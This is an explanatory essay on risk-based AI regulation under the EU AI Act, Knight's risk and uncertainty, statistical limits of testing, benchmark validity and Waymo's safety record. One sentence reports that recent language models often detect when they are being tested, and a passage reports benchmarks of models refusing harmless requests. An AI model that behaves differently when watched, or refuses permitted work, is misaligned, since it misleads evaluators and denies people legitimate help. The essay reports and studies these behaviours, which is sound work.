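# Risk-based AI regulation and the uncertainty that standards cannot settle

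## How risk-based AI regulation works

Under risk-based AI regulation, the duties of those who make and use an AI system grow with the harm the system might do. The makers of a spam filter have almost no duties, the makers of software that helps decide who gets a loan have many, and a few uses of AI are illegal. The most fully developed law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026.

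Suppose a software company trains a tool to rank job applicants, using several years of old applications and hiring decisions. The tool scores each new application against the vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list. A supermarket chain buys it to fill shop jobs. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Most of the duties fall on the provider. But under Article 25, in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the supermarket chain would itself become a provider if it put its own name on the tool, modified it substantially, or turned a general-purpose chatbot into a ranking tool.

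### Four levels

The company first has to work out which of four risk levels its tool falls into. The highest level consists of banned practices. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists nine of them, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Ranking applicants is not on the list, but software that read employees' moods from a webcam would be, unless it served a medical or safety purpose.

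High-risk systems, the next level down, are legal only if the provider meets a full set of product duties before sale. Systems at the level below carry only transparency duties. The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and a deployer that creates a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Everything else is largely unregulated, and in the Commission's view most AI systems pose little or no risk. The levels can overlap, so if the ranking tool also chats with applicants, its provider must meet the transparency duties as well as the high-risk ones. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Its rules depend on a model's capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

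### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. These laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods, and one of the Commission's examples is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route, so AI that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

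The ranking tool is covered by the other route, a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, policing, migration and the courts. Its employment entry includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Recruitment is listed because AI used there may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, according to the European Commission's guidance page *Employment*. The Commission also gives the example of a similar tool, whose scores are a primary input to the hiring decision and could rank lower or exclude candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities.

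Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The software company's tool would almost certainly not qualify, even if it only prepares decisions that recruiters make. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling under EU data-protection law. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, similarly tells employers that a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

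Still, the provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, which gives the authorities a record to check. In *The European Union’s AI Act*, the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung think this self-assessment weakened protection that was already limited.

The tool's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Nobody has measured the tool at this stage. In the Act, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The legislators judged this risk for applicant ranking as a category, so careful and careless ranking tools are in the same class. One practical advantage is that a company can know its duties before it writes any code.

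The list is limited by what legislators foresaw. The Commission can add uses only if they fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Any other addition requires new legislation. The list of bans has the same limitation. For example, apps that generate fake intimate images of real people were widely used before the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, banned them.

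### What the provider must do

Once the tool is in the high-risk class, the software company has seven sets of requirements to meet:

- Risk management: the company must run a continuous process that identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must reduce them until it judges what remains acceptable.
- Data: it must train and test the tool on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must examine them for bias.
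- Documentation: before sale, it must write technical documentation that demonstrates how the tool meets the requirements.
- Logging: it must build the tool so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime.
- Transparency: it must give deployers instructions that explain the tool's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, so that they can interpret its output.
- Human oversight: it must design the tool so that people can understand its limits, watch it at work, override its output and stop it.
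- Accuracy and robustness: it must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, keep to that level over the tool's life, and declare the accuracy figures in the instructions.

For a ranking tool, the data requirement may be the hardest to meet. If past hiring decisions favoured one group, a tool that learned from them can continue to favour it. To check for this bias, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, which are among the personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Article 4a lets the company process such data for this purpose only if other data would not be enough, and the company must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

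The requirements contain few numbers and depend largely on words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable". The company must test its tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand, but Article 9 does not specify, for example, the largest tolerable gap between the scores of men and women. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that should supply some of the missing detail.

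The supermarket chain has duties too. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also monitor the tool, suspend its use if a risk emerges, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. As an ordinary private employer, it does not have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it. That duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems.

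### Conformity assessment and the CE mark

Before the tool goes on sale, the company must show that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For applicant ranking, the company carries out the assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system, meaning its written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, complies with the Act. It uses its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets each requirement. Then it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

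If the tool meets the requirements, the company draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance. It then registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The mark is digital if the company supplies the tool digitally. The company can then put the tool on the market without an outside inspector having checked it.

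Some other high-risk systems do get an outside check. Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority, unless they have applied the relevant European standards in full. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure set by the relevant product law. A notified body can demand further tests, run its own, and, as a last resort, examine the trained model.

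Smuha and Yeung object that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or effective redress. The Act does provide some checks. Authorities can demand the documentation and logs once the tool is on the market, and a company that signs a false declaration is answerable for it. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, although it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. But the first two checks work only after the fact, and outside assessment is not yet required for these uses, so the only people who have assessed the ranking tool when it goes on sale may well be employees of the company that made it.

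### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties do not bind the software company yet. The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
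| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including applicant ranking |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Under the original text, the duties for listed uses would have started on 2 August 2026. The amending law postponed them by sixteen months, largely because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

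The later date also determines which tools are exempt. Under Article 111, the duties apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they take effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling the tool to private employers without meeting the seven requirements. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, the provider has until August 2030 to comply.

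### A product-safety law for software that learns

The CE mark and the procedure behind it are much older than AI regulation. Smuha and Yeung trace how the EU came to apply them to AI. The Commission at first resisted calls for new legislation and instead convened a group of 52 experts, about half of them from industry, to write voluntary ethics guidelines. The guidelines, published in 2019, set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. In 2020, a Commission white paper proposed making such requirements binding for high-risk systems and checking compliance as the EU does for ordinary goods. The model was the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for laws on toys, radio equipment, medical devices and many other products. Machinery is regulated in the same tradition, but the 2026 amendment returned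 AI in machines mostly to machinery law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes.

The scheme suits toys well. A manufacturer can pull on a teddy bear's eye with a set force and see whether it comes off. The result holds for every bear of the same design, in any child's bedroom, and will still hold next year. Everyone agrees that an eye that comes off is a hazard.

All of this is less certain with the ranking tool. No engineer wrote its scoring rule, which the tool derived from data. The European Commission concedes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, and that this makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring. The tool's performance depends on where it is used, so a test on the company's old applications may be a poor guide to how it treats people who apply to a supermarket. The harm is also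 different, because a rejected applicant cannot see discrimination in a single score. Discrimination shows up, if at all, when someone compares scores across many applicants, and people may disagree about whether the same comparison shows unfair treatment.

The legislators adapted the model by requiring risk management to continue after sale and use evidence from real use, and by requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning on the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. This exception is sensible if the provider can predict how its system will change. Smuha and Yeung still doubt that the model fits. They argue that it treats an AI system like a stand-alone product, when in practice the system is part of a larger arrangement of people and institutions. The deployer's duties partly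 address this objection because they cover how the recruiter uses the system, but they depend on what the provider has been able to find out and include in the instructions.

Each step from classification to market requires someone to know something about the tool. The software company has to foresee how the tool could cause harm, choose tests whose results will hold for the supermarket's applicants, and describe changes before they happen. The recruiter has to recognise a bad ranking. A toy manufacturer can usually meet demands of this sort, but it is an open question how far anyone can meet them for a system that learns its behaviour from data. The case for risk-based AI regulation depends on whether people can know enough about such a system to carry out these steps.

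## Risk and uncertainty

Article 3(2) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines risk only by the probability and severity of a harm. To apply this definition to the applicant-ranking tool, the software company needs to name a harm, such as the tool giving a qualified applicant a low rank because of a disability, and determine its probability and severity.

The Act does not specify how to combine the probability and severity of a harm. The usual method, as van de Poel and Robaey explain in *Safe-by-Design* (2017), is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. If a harm has a severity of 100 units and a probability of 1%, the expected harm is 1 unit.

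Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, traces the definition to law and insurance, where people are assumed to foresee harms and give them reasonable probabilities. She argues that this assumption fails for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose models. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, similarly objects that EU and US rules assume developers clearly understand the risks. Howell's criticism is a little unfair to the Act, which requires providers to collect information from real use after sale, a step that would hardly be needed if they knew every risk beforehand. But a provider still has to judge the risk before sale, when it may have very little information.

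### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where someone can measure the probability and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can. The difference depends on whether there is a group of similar cases. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn down, but it knows roughly how many in 100,000 will and can set its prices accordingly. With dice, anyone can calculate the odds without records. A manufacturer deciding whether to launch an unfamiliar product can't calculate the odds or get them from records, because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. Knight did not think the boundary was sharp, and noted that even true uncertainties show some regularity when someone groups them.

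By this test, AI systems produce plenty of ordinary risk. Suppose the ranking tool sometimes drops a page when it reads a scanned CV. After 200,000 CVs, the company can count how often this happens, and its records are better than those of most fire insurers. But the tool may also score people with a rare disability too low. The company can name this harm, but if only a handful of such people appear in its old files, it cannot say how likely the harm is.

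A large number of cases does not always help, either. *How AI Challenges Prudential Regulation* (Wang, 2024) gives the example of a bank whose AI model predicts which borrowers will default. With enough loans, the bank can work out the spread of losses that the model predicts. But it needs to know how far the model's predictions are from the true default rates, and good results on old data do not guarantee good results on new borrowers. The bank can count the actual defaults only after it has made the loans.

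### Ambiguity and ignorance

Knight's distinction concerns probabilities. Outcomes can be a problem too, and the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling, in *Keep it complex* (2010), combines both in a grid of four states. The ranking tool has an example of each:

| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities well known | Risk: the tool drops pages from CVs at a rate the company has counted | Ambiguity: the tool is equally accurate for men and women but shortlists more men, and people disagree about whether this is unfair |
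| Probabilities poorly known | Uncertainty: the tool may underrate people with a rare disability, and nobody can say how often | Ignorance: the tool may cause a harm that nobody has thought of |

More data will not settle the ambiguity example, because both sides can accept every number in it. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018), in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, argue that there may be no single best answer where people disagree about values or about what counts as harm. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, thinks this problem affects risk-based regulation from the start, because someone has to decide whose interests count before anyone can calculate a risk. The dispute over how much risk is acceptable is of the same kind.

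Ignorance is harder to illustrate, because anyone who can name a harm is no longer ignorant of it. For example, the company might test its tool for one employer at a time. It may not occur to anyone that if every supermarket in a city buys the tool, the same people will get low scores everywhere and find no shop work. Once someone thinks of this, it becomes an uncertainty, which the company can try to investigate.

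The standard historical example is CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. According to *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, by the sociologist of science Brian Wynne (2019), risk assessors approved CFCs in the 1960s without knowing that the gases rise into the stratosphere or how they react there. In 1985, a British team reported the hole in the ozone layer. NASA's satellites had also been measuring ozone, but NASA had programmed its software to treat such large changes as false data. So monitoring can fail for the same reason as the original assessment if its designers have already decided what they could plausibly find.

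Regulators have an understandable reply, and Wynne records an example from a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a UK biotechnology commission asked the chair of the committee that advised on genetically modified organisms about "unknown unknowns" in modified plants. The chair asked which unknowns the member meant, and later added, "We can't proceed on the basis of imaginings from some fevered brow." The chair had a point, because nobody can test for a harm that no one can describe. But Wynne argues that people can still recognise conditions in which ignorance is likely to be greater, such as when companies rush products to market from a young science, as they seem to be doing with much of AI.

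### When the outcome depends on people

Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, had already separated these states of knowledge. A further state, indeterminacy, has no cell in the grid. Van de Poel and Robaey, who draw on Wynne's work, use the word for cases where the future is still open, particularly because users and operators may do things that the designers did not expect. In the uncertainty example, there may be a true rate that nobody has measured, whereas with indeterminacy there is no rate yet because people have not made the choices that will determine it.

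The ranking tool's effects depend on such choices. One recruiter may read every application before looking at the scores, while another may open only the top ten. Applicants may learn which phrases raise a score and copy them from each other, so that the score no longer measures what it measured in testing. The company can study this, but even a perfect test of the software before sale would not show what recruiters and applicants will do with it.

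The Act covers some of this by requiring providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission's text extends to foreseeable human behaviour and interaction with other AI systems. This leaves out effects that providers can't reasonably foresee. A company can foresee that busy recruiters will skip the bottom of the list, but probably not how a recruitment market will change after thousands of employers have used ranking tools for five years.

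Designers can try to reduce indeterminacy by giving users less freedom. Van de Poel and Robaey warn that this may backfire, because users who can improvise sometimes notice and deal with hazards that the designers missed. For example, a recruiter who has to follow the ranking cannot choose a good applicant wrongly placed at the bottom.

### Two systems with the same severity

Suppose two AI systems can each cause one kind of harm, with a severity of 100. System A has been in use for years, and its provider has measured the probability of the harm at 1% a year for each copy, so its expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1. System B is new, and its provider knows only that the probability is between 0.01% and 10%. Its expected harm is therefore between 0.01 and 10, which means B may be anywhere from a hundred times safer than A to ten times more dangerous.

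Suppose a regulator puts any system with an expected harm above 2 into a stricter class. A belongs in the lower class. B belongs in the stricter class if the regulator uses the top of the range, and in the lower class if it uses the bottom. Article 3(2) does not settle which figure to use. The regulator could wait for better evidence, but if B is already on sale, that evidence will come from what happens to its users.

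The Act mostly avoids this problem when it classifies systems, because it does so largely by purpose. But the problem returns when a provider has to judge whether a listed system qualifies for the exemption for systems without significant risk, or whether the risk left after protective measures is acceptable. B's provider has an obvious reason to choose a figure near the bottom of the range, and an authority would find it hard to prove that figure wrong.

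During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a fuller definition of "significant risk". The text reproduced by Digital Policy Alert added the intensity and duration of the effects, and whether they could affect one person, many people or a particular group. The final Article 3 contains no such definition. The proposed definition would have helped B's provider account for the number of people affected, but the provider would still have had to choose a probability.

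The number of people affected matters because software comes in many copies. Suppose there are a thousand copies of each system and that, at any given failure rate, the copies fail independently. A will cause about ten failures a year, usually between 4 and 16. B will probably cause none if its true rate is 0.01%, but about a hundred if it is 10%, because every copy has the same flaw. Selling more copies of B therefore does not average out the danger the way insuring more houses does for a fire insurer. If one event, such as a faulty update, sets off the flaw in every copy, they may all fail on the same day. Wang quotes a similar warning from Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, in 2024 about financial firms relying on the same data and models.

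### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians and economists would say that B poses no real puzzle. In the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, so a rational person can always assign one. If someone offered B's lead engineer a series of bets on whether a copy will fail this year, she would switch at some odds from betting against failure to betting on it, and those odds would reveal her probability. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy seven postulates acts as if she had a definite probability for every event and chose the option with the highest expected value to her. If the engineer is rational in this sense, B has an expected harm just as A does, and the regulator can classify it.

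Knight had already conceded part of this. He wrote that for a single case taken on its own, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act, because they treat their best guess like any other probability. In practice, the regulator also has to allow B or stop it, and either choice depends on whether B's probability is high enough to justify stopping it, so a regulator who refuses to state a probability still relies on one.

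Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gave the best-known reply to doubts about Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He quoted the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that it was not clear how much anyone gained from the distinction. To answer this, he asked people to choose between bets.

One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but the player does not know how many there are of each. The player chooses an urn, draws a ball and wins $100 if it is red. Most people choose the first urn, and most choose it again when the winning colour changes to black.

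No set of probabilities fits both choices. If the player prefers the first urn when betting on red, she must think the chance of red in the second urn is below one half. If she also prefers it when betting on black, she must think the same of black. But every ball in the second urn is red or black, so the two chances must add up to one.

Ellsberg put choices like these to leading economists and statisticians. Some, including Paul Samuelson, chose in line with Savage's postulates. Others, including Savage himself, violated the postulates, thought about it, and decided to keep their choices.

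This exercise was informal, and it cannot show that the people who broke the postulates were right to do so. A Bayesian can say that Savage made a mistake and should have corrected it. But Savage had defended his postulates as rules that a reasonable person would want to follow after thinking them over, and some reasonable people who had thought them over did not want to follow them.

Ellsberg called the condition of the second urn "ambiguity", which is what Knight and Stirling call uncertainty. He found that many people facing it act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. His model takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, and the more a person trusts the estimate, the more weight it gets. Suppose the regulator's best estimate is 1% for both A and B, and the worst case for B is 10%. She trusts the estimate for A completely, so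 A scores 1. She gives the estimate for B a weight of 80%, so B scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. B goes into the stricter class even though the best estimates are the same.

### Two kinds of 1%

A Bayesian can reject Ellsberg's rule and still have good reason to treat A and B differently. Suppose B's engineer believes its failure rate is either 0.01% or 10%, and gives the higher rate a 9.9% chance. Her overall probability that a copy will fail is then 0.099 × 10% + 0.901 × 0.01%, or about 1%, the same as for A. With only one copy of each system, the expected harm would be equal, as Knight allowed.

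With a thousand copies, the expected number of failures is still ten for each. But A will cause about ten, while B has about a 90% chance of causing almost none and about a 10% chance of causing about a hundred.

New evidence also changes the two estimates by very different amounts. If the first copy of A that someone tests fails, the estimate stays at 1%, because years of records outweigh one failure. If the first copy of B fails, the estimate rises to 9.9%, because a failure is a thousand times more likely under the higher rate. A hundred tests without a failure would lower B's estimate almost to 0.01%. Testing B on a small scale before releasing it widely would therefore be sensible, provided that the tests resemble real use, but the same tests on A would be nearly a waste of money.

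Financial regulators already take this difference into account. Wang explains that the EU's insurance rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. An insurer covering a thousand copies would need money for roughly 20 failures of A, but roughly 115 of B. The AI Act's definition has no equivalent, and a provider that reports "1%" for B has given a probability just as A's provider has. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, proposes filling this gap by matching the Act's main requirements to the uncertainty of a risk as well as its severity.

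The insurance rule needs a believable spread of losses, though, and Wang points out that AI predictions usually come without one. A developer can train a model to estimate its own margin of error, but that estimate is also a prediction from the same model.

All the calculations for B used probabilities, so the Bayesians are right that we can reason about a system despite uncertainty. They are also right that someone has to decide about B, and that a stated number is easier to challenge than an unstated one. The problem is using a single figure in place of everything the engineer knows about how reliable that figure is.

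Her figure also depends on what she assumes about B's rate before she has data. If she considers every rate between 0.01% and 10% equally likely, B's average rate is about 5% and its expected harm about 5. If she instead considers each doubling of the rate equally likely, the average is about 1.4% and the expected harm about 1.4. Only the first assumption puts B in the stricter class, and she has no data on B that favours either. Stirling and colleagues call using a single probability distribution in such conditions a "pretence of knowledge".

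Something similar happens in real policy work. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies, a field with long experience of such calculations. Many of the studies gave very narrow ranges of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Anyone who read only one study would have thought the matter fairly settled. Stirling still considers risk methods appropriate for consumer products in normal use, airline safety and familiar diseases, where records are long and conditions change slowly. The same is true of some AI uses, such as the count of dropped CV pages.

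Assigning a probability helps least with ignorance. The people who assessed CFCs in the 1960s could have assigned a probability of a few percent to harms that nobody had thought of, but that would have given them no reason to measure the ozone layer.

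## What testing can show about an AI system's behaviour

When a company can name a harm but does not know its probability, the obvious next step is to test for it. Suppose the software company worries that its ranking tool sometimes gives one applicant another applicant's score. It runs 3,000 applications through the tool, checks every score and finds no mix-ups. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tool never mixes applicants up. A tool that did so once in every 10,000 applications on average would still pass this test about three times out of four.

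### The rule of three

A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test. If the tool fails on each application with probability p, it handles one application correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent applications in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

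(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a tool completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. To establish a given bound, a failure-free test has to be long enough that a tool failing at that rate would fail three times on average.

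If employers put a million applications a day through the tool, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 mix-ups a day, and the clean test can't rule that out. To rule out more than one a day, the company would need about three million trials without a mix-up. Real use would supply that many in three days, but any mix-ups would affect real applicants.

A single mix-up in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The company would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second mix-up, to bring it back to 0.1%.

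The 95% measures how reliably the test catches a tool that is worse than the bound. It is not the probability that this tool fails less than 0.1% of the time, which also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test, as it did for system B.

The calculation also assumes that the company ran one test and reported it. Suppose it builds ten versions of the tool, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, tests each on 3,000 new applications, and sells one that had no failures. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 40%. An authority that saw only the results for the version sold would see no failures.

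### Rare harms and the RAND calculation

The rule of three makes testing least practical for harms that are rare and serious. In 2016, the research organisation RAND examined whether test-driving could show that driverless cars were safe. Smith (2018) quotes the central calculation in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers at the time, developers would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. This figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

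At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to a RAND statistician quoted in Fortune (2016). The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's distance, yet Waymo still says on its safety page that it has too few miles to report a separate rate for fatal crashes. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a perfect record would barely meet the standard. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

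Injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rates are easier to compare. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference of 82% that chance cannot plausibly explain.

The company's own figures also have some outside support. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, analysed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The institute could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

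### Trials that repeat each other

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers can easily lose independence without noticing. Suppose the company's 3,000 test applications are 30 CVs, each in 100 slightly different wordings. If the tool handles one wording of a CV correctly, it will probably handle the other 99 correctly too. If the wording makes no difference, the company has in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

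Test designers should generate variations because language models can respond differently to small changes in wording, but it is a mistake to count every variation as a new trial. Test designers are often tempted to do so. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, which are standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring, and found that almost half used synthetic examples to increase their size.

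### Conditions that change

The second condition fails if the company's old files differ from the applications that the supermarket receives. Even if they match at first, applicants may start writing their CVs with a chatbot, and within a year the tool may be processing text of a kind that was rare in the test. A larger test on the old files would not solve this, because it would only measure more precisely how the tool performs on past applicants.

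Driving has the same problem, because an overall crash figure is a poor guide to what a buyer should expect in a new city. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than the human rate overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo points out that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so the comparison cannot show how its cars cope with it.

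Even when the test applications are fine, two models can get the same score and behave differently later. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They showed that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave very differently in use, sometimes when the only difference between them is the random numbers that training started from.

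Suppose the software company trains its ranking tool twice. One version gives weight to experience on a till, while the other relies on postcodes, because in the old files people who lived near the shop stayed longer in the job. Both pick out successful employees equally well in the test. In a new city, the second version ranks people higher or lower because of addresses that have nothing to do with the shop. A test with the postcodes removed would have revealed the difference, which adding more old applications would not. But someone would first have had to suspect the postcodes. D'Amour and colleagues wrote before today's large language models, but the argument applies to any system that can reach the same score in more than one way.

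Recent language models often detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

### What benchmarks measure

Many companies don't train their own models. If the software company builds its next ranking tool on a general-purpose language model, it may rely on the model's published benchmark scores, including a score for bias. That score is useful only if the benchmark has what researchers call construct validity, which means that it measures what it is meant to measure, in this case bias.

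In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined AI benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a difference between two models was due to chance. The review left out tests that companies develop and publish themselves, which may be better or worse.

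Benchmark questions published online can also end up in the training data of later models, and the benchmark then partly tests those models' memory. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because they had already seen some of the originals.

A benchmark may not measure the concept it is labelled with. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks well on one should usually rank well on the other. But for safety concepts such as bias and refusing harmful requests, rankings from benchmarks of the same concept often agreed only weakly.

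One of the benchmarks was BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the description doesn't say. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it is bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that rankings of models by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only bias result when they release a model, so an employer who reads it as a measure of fairness may mostly be seeing how well the model reasons.

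In another benchmark, models use details such as race, gender, age and education to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and the predictions are compared across groups. A model with more information about real income inequality may predict larger gaps and get a worse fairness score. Whether that is a fault depends on the model's use. In a hiring tool it probably is, but a researcher studying inequality may want the model to predict those gaps.

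Using the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another AI model, was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than being meant to measure the same thing.

Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad. As Desai and colleagues stress, a concept like bias may have several parts that do not correlate, and people may reasonably disagree about which part matters. But this doesn't help the software company much. The AI Act lets it choose its own metrics, and if bias benchmarks rank models differently, it can often find one on which its model scores well.

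Some benchmarks did work as their designers intended. Researchers created tests of "over-refusal" to catch models that refuse harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get full marks on an ordinary refusal test. Desai and colleagues found that models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores. A developer who runs both kinds of test can see how many more harmless requests a model refuses when it is made more cautious.

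### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's injury figures are among the best evidence available on any AI system. They cover hundreds of millions of miles of real use and are based on crash reports that outsiders can check. Yet in November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways.

According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles declared the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

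The ban and the injury figures concern different roads, so they do not contradict each other. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because, the company says, it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. No one could therefore have used its 82% figure to predict how its cars would handle a freeway closure.

Waymo's safety figures also leave out some events that the regulator treats as failures. The figures include only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incidents. A car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone therefore adds only crash-free miles. The regulator treated the same drive as a failure because a worker might be in the way next time. Any count of failures depends on how failure is defined, and a company that counts only injuries will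 learn about some hazards only when someone gets hurt.

The incidents were not independent either, since three cars running the same software made the same mistake at the same closure. Counting every car as a separate trial when applying the rule of three would therefore badly overstate the evidence from a day's driving.

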